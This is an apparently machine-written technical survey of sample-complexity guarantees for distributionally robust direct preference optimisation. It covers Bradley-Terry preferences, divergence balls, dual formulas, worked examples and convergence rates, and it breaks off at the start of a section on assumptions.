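# Sample complexity of distributionally robust preference optimisation

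## What does a sample-complexity guarantee for robust preference optimisation promise?

Preference optimisation methods adjust a language model to produce the responses people prefer. They learn from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two candidate responses and a label recording which response a rater preferred. Developers usually collect comparisons from a limited group of raters, then release the model to a larger and more varied public. Distributionally robust preference optimisation prepares for that mismatch by training the model to do well on every data distribution within a chosen distance of the one that produced the comparisons. A sample-complexity guarantee for such a method is a theorem stating that, given at least a specified number of comparisons, the trained model comes within ε of the best robust model with probability at least 1 − δ.

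### From comparisons to a loss

The theory needs a model of how raters choose, and work on robust preference optimisation mostly uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ an unobserved score $r^*(x,y)$, the reward. The probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

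$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give an even chance. A reward gap of 1.6 gives 83 per cent, and a gap of 4 gives 98 per cent.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to increase the expected reward of the language model's responses minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy. A policy here is the language model treated as a rule that assigns each response a probability. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before preference training, and KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

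Rafailov and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the regularised problem has a closed-form solution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and so cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy's own parameters θ. For a comparison $z$ with preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$,

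$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The formula's two ratios take the place of a separate penalty for straying from the reference policy, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. A smaller β lets the same reward gap move the policy further from the reference. If the labels support a reward gap of 1.6 and β = 1, the policy that fits them multiplies the reference policy's odds in favour of the preferred response by $e^{1.6}$, about 5. With β = 0.1, the factor is $e^{16}$, nearly nine million.

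### When raters and users differ

Rafailov and colleagues left open how a DPO policy behaves outside its training distribution. In an invented example of what can go wrong, a prompt has a thorough response, which scores 2 for thoroughness and 0 for brevity, and a brief response, which scores the reverse. The raters weight thoroughness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, so their reward gap is 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6 and 83 per cent of their labels favour the thorough response. The later users weight the same qualities at 0.2 and 0.8, so their gap is −1.2 and only 23 per cent of them prefer the thorough response.

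With unlimited labels from the raters, DPO learns the 83 per cent exactly. Its expected loss is 0.45 on the raters and 1.41 on the users. A model that treated the two responses as equally good would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on either group, so the trained model's loss on the users is about twice what indifference would give. More comparisons from the same raters would not reduce it, because the model already matches their preferences exactly.

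*Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (Lee and Raginsky, 2017) gives an even simpler example. The data are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One decision rule has zero loss in that range but an enormous loss from 1 upwards, while the other has a loss of 1 everywhere. Ordinary training picks the first rule however large the sample, but that rule becomes the wrong choice if the data drift slightly past 1.

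Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, produced the rater-user failure in an experiment. They used a classifier to score texts for anger and fear, mixed the scores into one reward, and generated preference labels from it with the Bradley-Terry model. The training labels emphasised fear, and the evaluation shifted the weight towards anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and degraded markedly as the weight shifted, while the performance of two robust variants stayed steady across the range. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism, but because the labels were synthetic, it does not show how far real raters and users diverge.

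### The robust problem

Write $P_0$ for the nominal distribution, the one from which the training comparisons come. In the set-up of Xu and colleagues it has three ingredients: a source of prompts, a policy that generates two independent responses to each prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model that supplies the label. The ambiguity set of radius ρ contains every distribution over comparisons that lies within distance ρ of the nominal one:

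$$\mathcal{U}(\rho) = \{P : D(P, P_0) \le \rho\}.$$

The distance $D$ may be the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance (how far probability must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other), or the total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event). The choice determines which shifts count as small. Robust control also draws this kind of ball around a model of a system's dynamics, as *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes.

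The robust loss of a parameter vector is its largest expected loss over the ambiguity set, and robust DPO seeks the parameters that make this as small as possible:

$$L_\rho(\theta) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}(\rho)} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}[\ell(z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_\rho \in \arg\min_{\theta} L_\rho(\theta).$$

The vector $\theta_\rho$ is the robust minimiser. The order of the two operations matters because training must choose a single θ before the maximum selects the distribution on which that θ does worst. At ρ = 0 the set contains only $P_0$, and the problem reduces to ordinary DPO. Both ρ and β make training more cautious, but β limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, whereas ρ sets how far the data may move from the nominal distribution.

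In the invented case, with the prompt and responses fixed, the total variation distance between two populations is simply the difference in the share preferring the thorough response. The users lie 0.60 from the raters. Elementary calculus then gives the robust minimiser for any radius:

| Radius ρ | Predicted share preferring the thorough response | Robust loss | Loss on raters | Loss on users |
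|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Robust training protects the users by weakening the preference the model learns from the raters. At a radius of about 0.33 or more, the model favours neither response. A guarantee on the robust loss still holds there, even though the model has learned nothing from this comparison.

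Because $P_0$ is not known exactly, training replaces it with the empirical distribution, which puts weight 1/n on each of the n comparisons, and minimises the resulting empirical robust loss $\hat L_\rho(\theta)$. The minimiser is $\hat\theta$. Computing a maximum over infinitely many distributions from one dataset requires a reformulation with its own theory. Lee and Raginsky distinguish two reasons for drawing a ball around the data. Much earlier work used the ball to compensate for having few samples and still judged the result on $P_0$ alone. Lee and Raginsky instead judge it on the worst distribution near $P_0$, because they expect the data to drift after training. The guarantees for robust DPO use the ball in this second way. The radius stays fixed as n grows, so $\hat\theta$ approaches $\theta_\rho$, which generally differs from the ordinary DPO solution.

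### Three quantities that a bound can control

The most direct target is the excess robust loss, $L_\rho(\hat\theta) - L_\rho(\theta_\rho)$, the amount by which the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the best achievable worst-case loss. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, bound its expectation for robust DPO with total variation distance. Their training takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps, each using a minibatch of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ comparisons up to a logarithmic factor, so they put the total at order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ comparisons.

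Xu and colleagues instead bound the parameter error, the Euclidean distance $\|\hat\theta - \theta_\rho\|$. They do so for log-linear policies, whose response probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a linear score of fixed features. Curvature connects this quantity to the excess robust loss. If the robust loss bends upwards by at least μ in every direction, then

$$L_\rho(\hat\theta) - L_\rho(\theta_\rho) \;\ge\; \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta_\rho\|^2 ,$$

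and an excess robust loss of order $n^{-1/2}$ forces the parameter error down to order $n^{-1/4}$. Going back is wasteful. With features of length at most one, the DPO loss changes by at most 2β per unit of parameter distance, so a parameter error of order $n^{-1/4}$ certifies an excess robust loss of only that same order, which is weaker than the bound the argument started from.

Parameter error is also easy to misread because it measures distance from the robust minimiser, not from the parameters that best describe the raters. In the row for ρ = 0.2 above, the robust minimiser predicts 63 per cent where the true share among raters is 83 per cent, and no amount of data would close that gap.

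A developer would most like to control the value of the resulting policy, which is the average reward of the responses it generates, usually less the KL penalty. A small preference loss does not guarantee high value. The loss measures how well the policy ranks pairs of responses that another policy wrote, and a policy may rank those well while favouring some response that the data never covered. Value bounds therefore need an overlap condition, which the literature calls concentrability. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives an example, though it deals with over-optimisation and not with shifted populations. In its bound, the value lost relative to the best policy depends on how well the data cover that one policy and on the error in the estimated reward gaps.

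Mandal and colleagues also have a value bound for the robust setting, but for their version of RLHF, not DPO. It concerns the worst value over prompt distributions in a total variation ball. Getting within order ε of the best takes minibatches of size order $\varepsilon^{-4}$, and the proof assumes, among other things, that the optimal policy overlaps with every policy produced during training.

### From a rate to a number of comparisons

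A rate turns into a sample size by solving for n. If the parameter error is at most $C n^{-1/4}$ for some constant $C$, then

$$C n^{-1/4} \le \varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n \ge (C/\varepsilon)^4 ,$$

whereas an error of at most $C n^{-1/2}$ requires only $n \ge (C/\varepsilon)^2$. With $C = 1$ and a target of 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons against 100. With a target of 0.01 it is 100 million against 10,000. Halving the target multiplies the requirement by 16 in one case and by 4 in the other. Xu and colleagues prove the $n^{-1/4}$ rate for robust DPO and an $n^{-1/2}$ rate for ordinary DPO (in a norm weighted by the data), and they called a sharper analysis of the robust case an open question.

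Papers bound different quantities, so their exponents are not directly comparable. Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, give two bounds on the squared parameter error, a slow rate of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ and a fast rate of order $d/n$, where d is the number of features. To bring the parameter error itself down to ε, these require n of order $d/\varepsilon^4$ and $d/\varepsilon^2$ respectively. A theorem may also use ε as a tolerance on the loss. If the excess robust loss is of order $n^{-1/2}$, reaching ε takes order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ comparisons. This is the same exponent as the fast rate, but the curvature inequality converts that loss bound into the slow rate for the parameter error.

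The required number of comparisons, n, depends only weakly on the confidence level. In the theorem of Xu and colleagues, n grows in proportion to log(2/δ), so going from 90 per cent confidence to 99.9 per cent multiplies it by about 2.5. The constant $C$, which reflects the curvature of the loss and the coverage of the data, has a much larger effect. Under the slow rate, n grows with the fourth power of $C$, so a constant ten times larger requires ten thousand times as many comparisons.

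### From the dataset to deployment

Let $Q$ be the distribution of comparisons that the model would face after release, with its users in place of the raters. If $Q$ lies in the ambiguity set, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset,

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(z;\hat\theta)]}_{\text{deployment loss}} \;\le\; \underbrace{L_\rho(\hat\theta)}_{\text{population robust loss}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\hat L_\rho(\hat\theta)}_{\text{empirical robust loss}} + \; e_n(\delta),$$

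where the sampling error $e_n(\delta)$ shrinks as n grows, typically like $n^{-1/2}$. This chain is what makes a guarantee useful. The empirical robust loss depends only on the training comparisons, so a developer could in principle bound the loss on a population that has never supplied a single label.

Bounding the deployment loss by the population robust loss needs no statistics, because a maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. The bound can be loose, but Lee and Raginsky limit the gap for Wasserstein balls of radius $\rho$. If the loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance between data points, the robust loss exceeds the loss on any distribution in the ball by at most $2G\rho$. The robust loss is therefore close to the loss on every distribution in the ball when $G$ and $\rho$ are small.

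The sample size n enters in the step from population to empirical robust loss. The bound at this step has to hold for all θ at once, because training chose $\hat\theta$ using the same sample. A bound for one θ fixed in advance, such as the lemma that Xu and colleagues prove for their Wasserstein loss, does not cover a θ that depends on the data unless a further argument extends it. Lee and Raginsky prove a bound that holds for all hypotheses at once, with terms of order $n^{-1/2}$ that depend on the richness of the hypothesis class. Their most general inequality also has a term that grows with the radius and does not vanish as n grows, but under a smoothness assumption they obtain an excess robust loss that vanishes at order $n^{-1/2}$. If the sampling error bound holds for all θ and in both directions, the chain implies that the deployment loss is at most $L_\rho(\theta_\rho) + 2e_n(\delta)$,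 the best achievable worst-case loss plus twice the sampling error.

The guarantee does not cover a deployment distribution outside the set. In the invented case with ρ = 0.2, the robust loss is 0.66, but the users are at distance 0.60 and incur a loss of 0.87. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the deployment distribution lies in the set. If the loss is smooth, it can still be bounded outside the set. For the Wasserstein distance of order one, mixing $P_0$ with $Q$ gives a distribution on the edge of the ball, so a deployment distribution at distance ρ′ > ρ incurs a loss at most $G(\rho' - \rho)$ above the robust loss. Without smoothness or a similar property of the loss, the chain gives no bound beyond the radius.

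The training comparisons contain no information about the users, so they cannot be used to check whether the condition holds. Lee and Raginsky treat a favourable case, in which the inputs shift but their relation to the labels stays the same, so unlabelled samples from the new population are enough to estimate the distance. The case is unfavourable when raters and users judge the same two responses differently, because their prompts may look identical and only labels from the users would show the shift.

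The centre of the ball can be wrong as well as its radius. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) points out that, in a related problem, an incorrect estimate at the centre makes the worst-case optimisation hedge over the wrong ball. More data with the same fault would only locate that ball more precisely.

### The first treatments

Before these guarantees appeared, Wu and colleagues applied distributional robustness to DPO in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) to handle noisy and erroneous preference pairs. According to Xu and colleagues, that work neither addresses distribution shift nor offers theoretical guarantees.

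The first two papers with finite-sample theory for distribution shift appeared at nearly the same time in early 2025, and each cites the other as concurrent. Xu and colleagues used Wasserstein and KL balls and bounded the parameter error. Mandal and colleagues, who focused mainly on changes in the prompts, used total variation balls, bounded the excess robust loss, and covered reward-based RLHF as well as DPO. The results are hard to rank because they use different distances and bound different quantities. Later in 2025, Sahu and Wells claimed the first fast rate under preference shift, and *TPO* (2026) has since split the shift into changes in the mix of groups, in the prompts and in the labels.

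## How is a worst case over many distributions estimated from one dataset?

The robust loss is a maximum over infinitely many distributions, but the developer has n comparisons from only one of them, the nominal distribution $P_0$. For the distances in common use, a duality formula turns the maximum into a minimum over a single variable. The formula consists mostly of averages under $P_0$, which the developer can estimate from the sample. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the distance, and for one of the distances, no sample size is large enough for some losses.

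### What each distance permits

Total variation (TV), chi-squared and KL all measure a shift through the density ratio $r(z)$, the factor by which a distribution $Q$ multiplies the probability that $P_0$ gives to the comparison $z$. A ratio of 2 means that comparisons like $z$ become twice as common. Writing $\mathbb{E}$ for an average under $P_0$,

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\lvert r-1\rvert, \qquad D_{\chi^2} = \mathbb{E}\,(r-1)^2, \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r\log r\,].$$

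Suppose that 1 per cent of the training comparisons concern medical questions and the radius is 0.2. Under TV distance, which measures how much probability moves regardless of where it goes, the medical share can grow to 21 per cent. Chi-squared divergence squares the relative change, so it penalises large increases heavily and limits the share to 5.5 per cent. KL divergence penalises large ratios less than chi-squared does, and the share can reach 12 per cent.

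A chi-squared or KL ball contains only reweightings of $P_0$, because every distribution in it gives probability zero to any comparison that has probability zero under $P_0$. A general TV ball also contains distributions that give such comparisons positive probability, although many treatments exclude these and consider only reweightings.

The Wasserstein distance works differently. It needs a distance $d(z,z')$ between individual comparisons, usually computed from numerical features of the texts:

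$$W_p(Q,P_0) = \Big(\min_{\text{plans}}\ \mathbb{E}\, d(z,z')^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where a plan says which part of the probability at $z$ goes to which $z'$. If the later users phrase familiar requests in words that no rater ever saw, no reweighting of the training data covers them. A Wasserstein ball does cover them if the features place the new phrasings near the old ones.

Definitions of the chi-squared divergence differ by a factor of one half. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) includes the factor, while Sahu and Wells leave it out, so a radius of 0.1 in the first paper describes the same set as a radius of 0.2 in the second. The formulas here leave it out unless stated otherwise.

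### From a search over distributions to a search over one number

TV, chi-squared and KL are all of the form $\mathbb{E} f(r)$ for a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and one argument covers them together. Fix θ and write $\ell$ for the loss of a comparison. The worst case is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}[r\ell]$ over density ratios that average to 1 and satisfy $\mathbb{E} f(r) \le \rho$. Take any price $s > 0$ for using up the radius and any number η. For every permitted ratio,

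$$\mathbb{E}[r\ell] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[r\ell] + s\big(\rho - \mathbb{E} f(r)\big) + \eta\,(1-\mathbb{E} r) \;\le\; s\rho + \eta + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{t\ge 0}\big\{t(\ell-\eta) - s f(t)\big\}\Big].$$

The first inequality holds because the added terms are zero or positive. The second replaces $r$ with the best single number $t$ for each comparison separately. This removes the search over distributions, because the best $t$ depends only on that comparison's loss and on $s$ and η. The right-hand side no longer contains $r$, so it bounds the expected loss under every distribution in the ball. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) builds on Shapiro's theorem that the bound is exact for the best choice of $s$ and η.

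For each of the three distances, calculus eliminates one of the two numbers. Call the remaining one α, the dual variable.

For KL, the worst case is

$$L_\rho = \min_{\alpha>0}\Big\{\alpha\rho + \alpha\log \mathbb{E}\, e^{\ell/\alpha}\Big\},$$

and the worst distribution weights each comparison in proportion to $e^{\ell/\alpha}$. A large α leaves the weights nearly equal, and a small one concentrates them on the highest losses. Duchi and Namkoong point out that the KL worst case is finite only if the exponential average exists, which fails for losses with heavy tails.

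For chi-squared, it is

$$L_\rho = \min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha + \sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,(\ell-\alpha)_+^2}\Big\},$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. This is Duchi and Namkoong's formula after allowing for the factor of one half, and the worst-case weights are proportional to $(\ell-\alpha)_+$. As long as no comparison loses all its weight, the minimum has a closed form: the mean loss plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the loss. Namkoong and Duchi had used this connection in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016), where the chi-squared worst case serves as a convex substitute for the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.

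For TV, setting $f(t)=\tfrac12\lvert t-1\rvert$ in the general bound gives

$$L_\rho = \min_{\alpha\le M}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\max(\ell,\alpha) + \rho\,(M-\alpha)\Big\},$$

where $M$ is the largest loss that $P_0$ can produce. The worst distribution takes a share ρ of probability away from the comparisons with the lowest losses and puts all of it on the highest. Here α marks the loss level below which comparisons lose their weight. Unlike everything else in these formulas, $M$ is not an average.

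For the Wasserstein distance, α is a price on movement:

$$L_\rho = \min_{\alpha\ge 0}\Big\{\alpha\rho^p + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{z'}\big\{\ell(z') - \alpha\, d(z,z')^p\big\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

The formula moves each comparison to the point where its loss, minus a penalty for the distance moved, is highest. When $p=1$ and the loss changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance, a penalty of $G$ per unit is at least as large as any gain from moving, so the worst case is at most the mean loss plus $G\rho$. Evaluating the formula still requires searching over all possible comparisons $z'$ for each data point, which is hard when $z'$ is text. Duchi and Namkoong consider this a drawback of Wasserstein balls and say that tractable reformulations exist only in restricted cases.

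To estimate any of these from data, the developer replaces the averages under $P_0$ with averages over the n comparisons, which gives exactly the empirical robust loss. For chi-squared, sorting the n losses and searching over α takes on the order of $n\log n$ operations. The gradient of the worst case with respect to θ is the ordinary gradient with each comparison's term multiplied by its worst-case weight.

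The dual also explains why the maximum over a KL ball around the sample can be close to the maximum over a KL ball around $P_0$, even when the two balls have no distribution in common. This happens when $P_0$ is continuous, because every distribution in the ball around the sample puts all its probability on at most n comparisons. If the sample version of the dual is within some error of the true version at every relevant α, their minima differ by at most that error, and so do the two maxima.

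### Five losses

Suppose that $P_0$ gives equal probability to five comparisons, with losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 2.0. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.63. With ρ = 0.2, the worst distributions in the three reweighting balls are:

| Loss | Nominal weight | TV | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.115 | 0.099 |
| 0.4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.118 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.140 |
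| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.167 |
| 2.0 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.475 |
| Expected loss | 0.80 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.24 |

Under TV, all the weight of the easiest comparison moves to the hardest, which raises the average loss by 0.2 × (2.0 − 0.2) = 0.36. Under chi-squared, each comparison's weight changes in proportion to its loss's distance from the mean, and the closed form gives a worst-case loss of 0.8 + √0.2 × 0.63 = 1.08. Under KL, the minimum is at α = 1.15, which makes the hardest comparison almost five times as likely as the easiest.

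A Wasserstein worst case cannot be calculated from this table alone, because it depends on the loss at comparisons near these five. If the loss can keep rising at a rate of $G$ per unit of distance, the worst case for $p=1$ is 0.8 + 0.2$G$. Doubling the scale of the features halves $G$, so the same radius gives half as much protection.

The three reweighting distances have no common scale either. Measuring each worst distribution with all three shows how far apart they are:

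| Worst distribution in the ball of | TV distance | Chi-squared divergence | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Chi-squared | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| KL | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Raising the worst-case loss to 1.16 requires a radius of 0.20 in TV, 0.32 in chi-squared and about 0.14 in KL. The KL divergence never exceeds this version of the chi-squared divergence, so at equal radii the KL ball contains the chi-squared ball and its worst case is at least as high. Whether TV or KL gives the higher worst case depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.2, the KL worst case is higher. At 0.8, the TV worst case is higher, because the TV ball already includes the distribution that puts all the probability on the loss of 2.0, while the KL ball does not include it until the radius reaches log 5, about 1.6. An experiment that runs a TV method and a KL method at the same ρ therefore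 does not compare them at the same level of protection.

The example also shows an error in Proposition 6.2 of Sahu and Wells, where the chi-squared dual has $\sqrt{2\rho}$ in front of the second root. The standard form has $\sqrt{1+\rho}$, or $\sqrt{1+2\rho}$ if the divergence carries the factor of one half. With ρ = 0.2 and α = −10, the printed expression equals about −3.2 on the five losses, although no worst case can be lower than their mean of 0.8. The expression decreases without limit as α decreases, and this happens for every radius below one half. Their training algorithm for chi-squared contains the same expression, so a literal implementation would have no minimum at such radii. The error does not affect their chi-squared convergence theorem, whose proof uses the mean-plus-standard-deviation form and assumes the condition under which that form is correct.

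### Estimates that are too low on average

A worst case estimated from a sample tends to be too low. With a single comparison there is nothing to reweight, so the estimate is that comparison's loss. Averaged over draws from the five losses, this estimate is 0.80, while the TV worst case is 1.16. With two comparisons the average estimate is 0.93. More generally, the dual minimises the expression over α on the sample, and a minimum fitted to a sample is on average no higher than the true minimum.

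For the chi-squared ball, Levy and colleagues bound this shortfall by a term of order $\sqrt{(1+\rho)\log n/n}$ times the largest possible loss. In their image-classification experiments, it was negligible in batches as small as 10. Mandal and colleagues have to control the same kind of bias for robust DPO, because their training estimates the worst case from minibatches.

### A loss that the sample almost never contains

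No number of comparisons guarantees an accurate estimate of the worst case over a TV ball of reweightings. Suppose the loss is 1 with probability $1/n^2$ and 0 otherwise. The chance that n comparisons include a loss of 1 is at most $1/n$, or 0.1 per cent for n = 1,000. Otherwise every loss in the sample is 0, and so is the estimated worst case. The true worst case is $\rho + 1/n^2$, because the TV ball lets a share ρ of probability move onto the comparisons with loss 1, however rare they are.

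A different estimator would not help. The sample looks almost exactly as it would if the loss were always 0, and the worst case would then be 0. When the sample contains only zeros, any estimator gives the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong by at least about ρ/2 in one of them.

Training can go wrong in the same way. Suppose training sets a parameter θ between 0 and 1, the common comparisons have loss $(\rho/2)(1-\theta)$, and the rare one has loss θ. If the sample lacks the rare comparison, training sets θ = 1, which makes every loss in the sample 0. The robust loss is slightly more than ρ at θ = 1, but only ρ/2 at θ = 0.

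In the TV formula, the average $\mathbb{E}\max(\ell,\alpha)$ is easy to estimate from samples, so all of the error comes from $M$, the largest loss. The problem disappears when $M$ is known from elsewhere. A similar pattern appears in robust reinforcement learning, where an agent prepares for changes in its environment. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Panaganti and Kalathil, 2023) considers environments with a known, finite list of states, and its TV ball may put probability on any of them. Its sample size for TV does not depend on how rare any state is. For KL, which can only reweight the states that do occur, the paper gives two alternative bounds. One grows as the inverse square of the smallest positive transition probability, and the other grows exponentially with the length of the task.

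Wasserstein balls avoid the rare-loss problem for a similar reason. The search over $z'$ covers all possible comparisons, including unsampled ones, whose loss is a known function of θ. The method then requires a metric on texts that places the harmful comparison at a sensible distance from the common ones.

The rare loss causes less error under the other two reweighting distances. With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.2, the chi-squared worst case is only 0.00045, so an estimate of zero is nearly right. The KL worst case is 0.022, so the same estimate is further off. If n rises to a million and the rare probability falls with it to $1/n^2$, the KL error shrinks only to 0.009, because it falls roughly as one over the logarithm of n.

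### Attainable rates and their limits

Duchi and Namkoong turned this dependence on the distance into matching upper and lower bounds. They work with a family of divergences indexed by a number $k$,

$$f_k(t) = \frac{t^k - kt + k - 1}{k(k-1)},$$

in which $k=2$ is chi-squared with the factor of one half and the limit $k\to1$ is KL. The smaller $k$ is, the more slowly the charge for a large density ratio grows, and the more a ball of given radius can inflate a rare event.

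For losses between 0 and a fixed maximum and for any $k>1$, they prove that the empirical worst case differs from the true one by at most order

$$n^{-\min\{1/2,\;(k-1)/k\}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The bound extends to all θ at once if the loss varies smoothly with θ, at the price of a further factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, and then it also covers the excess robust loss of the trained parameters. For $k\ge2$ the rate is the familiar $n^{-1/2}$. At $k=1.5$ it is $n^{-1/3}$ and at $k=1.25$ it is $n^{-1/5}$. If all constants were 1, an error of 0.1 would take 100, 1,000 and 100,000 comparisons respectively.

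A version of the rare-loss example explains the exponent. An event with probability $1/n$ is missing from a sample of size $n$ about 37 per cent of the time. For a ball of fixed radius $\rho$, the density ratio on that event can be as large as the $t$ that solves $f_k(t)/n\approx\rho$, which grows like $n^{1/k}$. The event then has probability of order $n^{1/k}/n = n^{-(k-1)/k}$ under the worst distribution, so a sample without it underestimates the worst-case expected loss by an amount of that order. Duchi and Namkoong make this argument rigorous using losses that take only two values, and prove that no estimator can beat the rate in $n$ by more than logarithmic factors. They prove the same for choosing $\theta$, using the loss $\theta x$ with $x$ between −1 and 1.

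Their upper bound excludes KL because the lower bounds rule out a guaranteed rate of the form $n^{-c}$, for any $c>0$, for the KL worst case over all bounded losses. The lower bounds apply to any divergence whose $f$ grows no faster than $t^k$, and KL's $f$, $t\log t$, grows more slowly than $t^k$ for every $k>1$. KL guarantees for preference optimisation with an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ must therefore exclude the difficult cases by assumption. Sahu and Wells do so by requiring the best α to be above a fixed positive minimum. In the rare-loss example with n = 1,000, the best α is about 0.1, and it approaches 0 as n grows. The minimum also enters their KL slow-rate bound through an exponential factor, so a small minimum makes the guarantee very weak.

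At the other end of the family, as $k$ grows without limit, the ball caps the density ratio. If no comparison may become more than $1/a$ times as common as it was in the nominal distribution, the worst case is the average loss over the worst share $a$ of that distribution, called conditional value at risk. With $a=0.5$ the five losses give 1.24, the same as the KL ball to two decimals, but the rare loss now contributes only $2/n^2$. For losses of at most 1, Levy and colleagues show that the sample estimate of conditional value at risk is biased downward by at most order $1/\sqrt{an}$. A developer who can state the size of the smallest group that must be protected can therefore estimate this target, but smaller groups get no protection.

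The constants in the upper bounds are too large for planning a dataset. For a single fixed θ, losses between 0 and 1, a chi-squared radius ρ of 0.2 and 90 per cent confidence, Duchi and Namkoong's inequality guarantees an error of 0.83 with a million comparisons, barely better than the trivial bound of 1. An error of 0.1 would take nearly 90 million. Estimating an ordinary average to the same accuracy takes about 150 by Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of bounded quantities. Part of the gap comes from a factor in Duchi and Namkoong's bound that grows as the radius shrinks. Their inequality is clearly loose for small radii, because the robust loss at ρ = 0 is an ordinary average.

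A method with a slow worst-case rate can still do well on a given problem. In one simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on 100 examples with five features, then rotated the true decision rule away from the one that had generated the training data. Ordinary training had the lowest loss without a shift. Under large shifts, the method with $k=1.5$ did best, ahead of $k=2$ and $k=4$, despite its slower guaranteed rate. Its extra protection against shifts reduced the loss by more than its extra sampling error increased it, though the data were Gaussian and contained none of the rare, extreme losses that the lower bounds depend on.

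Duchi and Namkoong also prove that for one fixed $P_0$ the parameter error shrinks at the usual $n^{-1/2}$ rate for divergences that grow at least as fast as some $t^k$ with $k>1$. The result requires a unique robust minimiser, a dual objective that curves upwards around its minimum, and losses with enough finite moments. It is compatible with the lower bounds because those use a new, harder $P_0$ for each $n$. A developer has a single $P_0$, but the limit theorem does not give the sample size at which the faster rate begins. That size depends on how rare the most damaging comparisons are, and the developer cannot tell from a sample whether it has missed them.

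## Which assumptions do the guarantees need, and when do they fail?

Duchi and Namkoong's bounds apply to almost any bounded loss. Guarantees for robust DPO concern one particular loss, and often the parameters as well, so they need further assumptions about the comparisons and the policy. Xu and colleagues and Sahu and Wells work from nearly the same list. For robust DPO, the two kinds of bound require the following:

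| Assumption | Bound on excess robust loss | Bound on parameter error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons are independent draws from $P_0$ | Required | Required |
| Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model | Not required | Not required |
| Features have norm at most 1 and parameters norm at most $B$, which caps the loss | Required | Required |
| Policies are log-linear in known features | Not required | Required |
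| Comparisons cover every feature direction under every distribution in the ambiguity set | Not required | Required |
| The best α stays above a positive minimum (KL only) | Required | Required |

Both bounds also require training to find the exact minimiser of the empirical robust loss. If training does not reach it, the remaining gap in empirical robust loss adds to the excess robust loss.

### Independent comparisons

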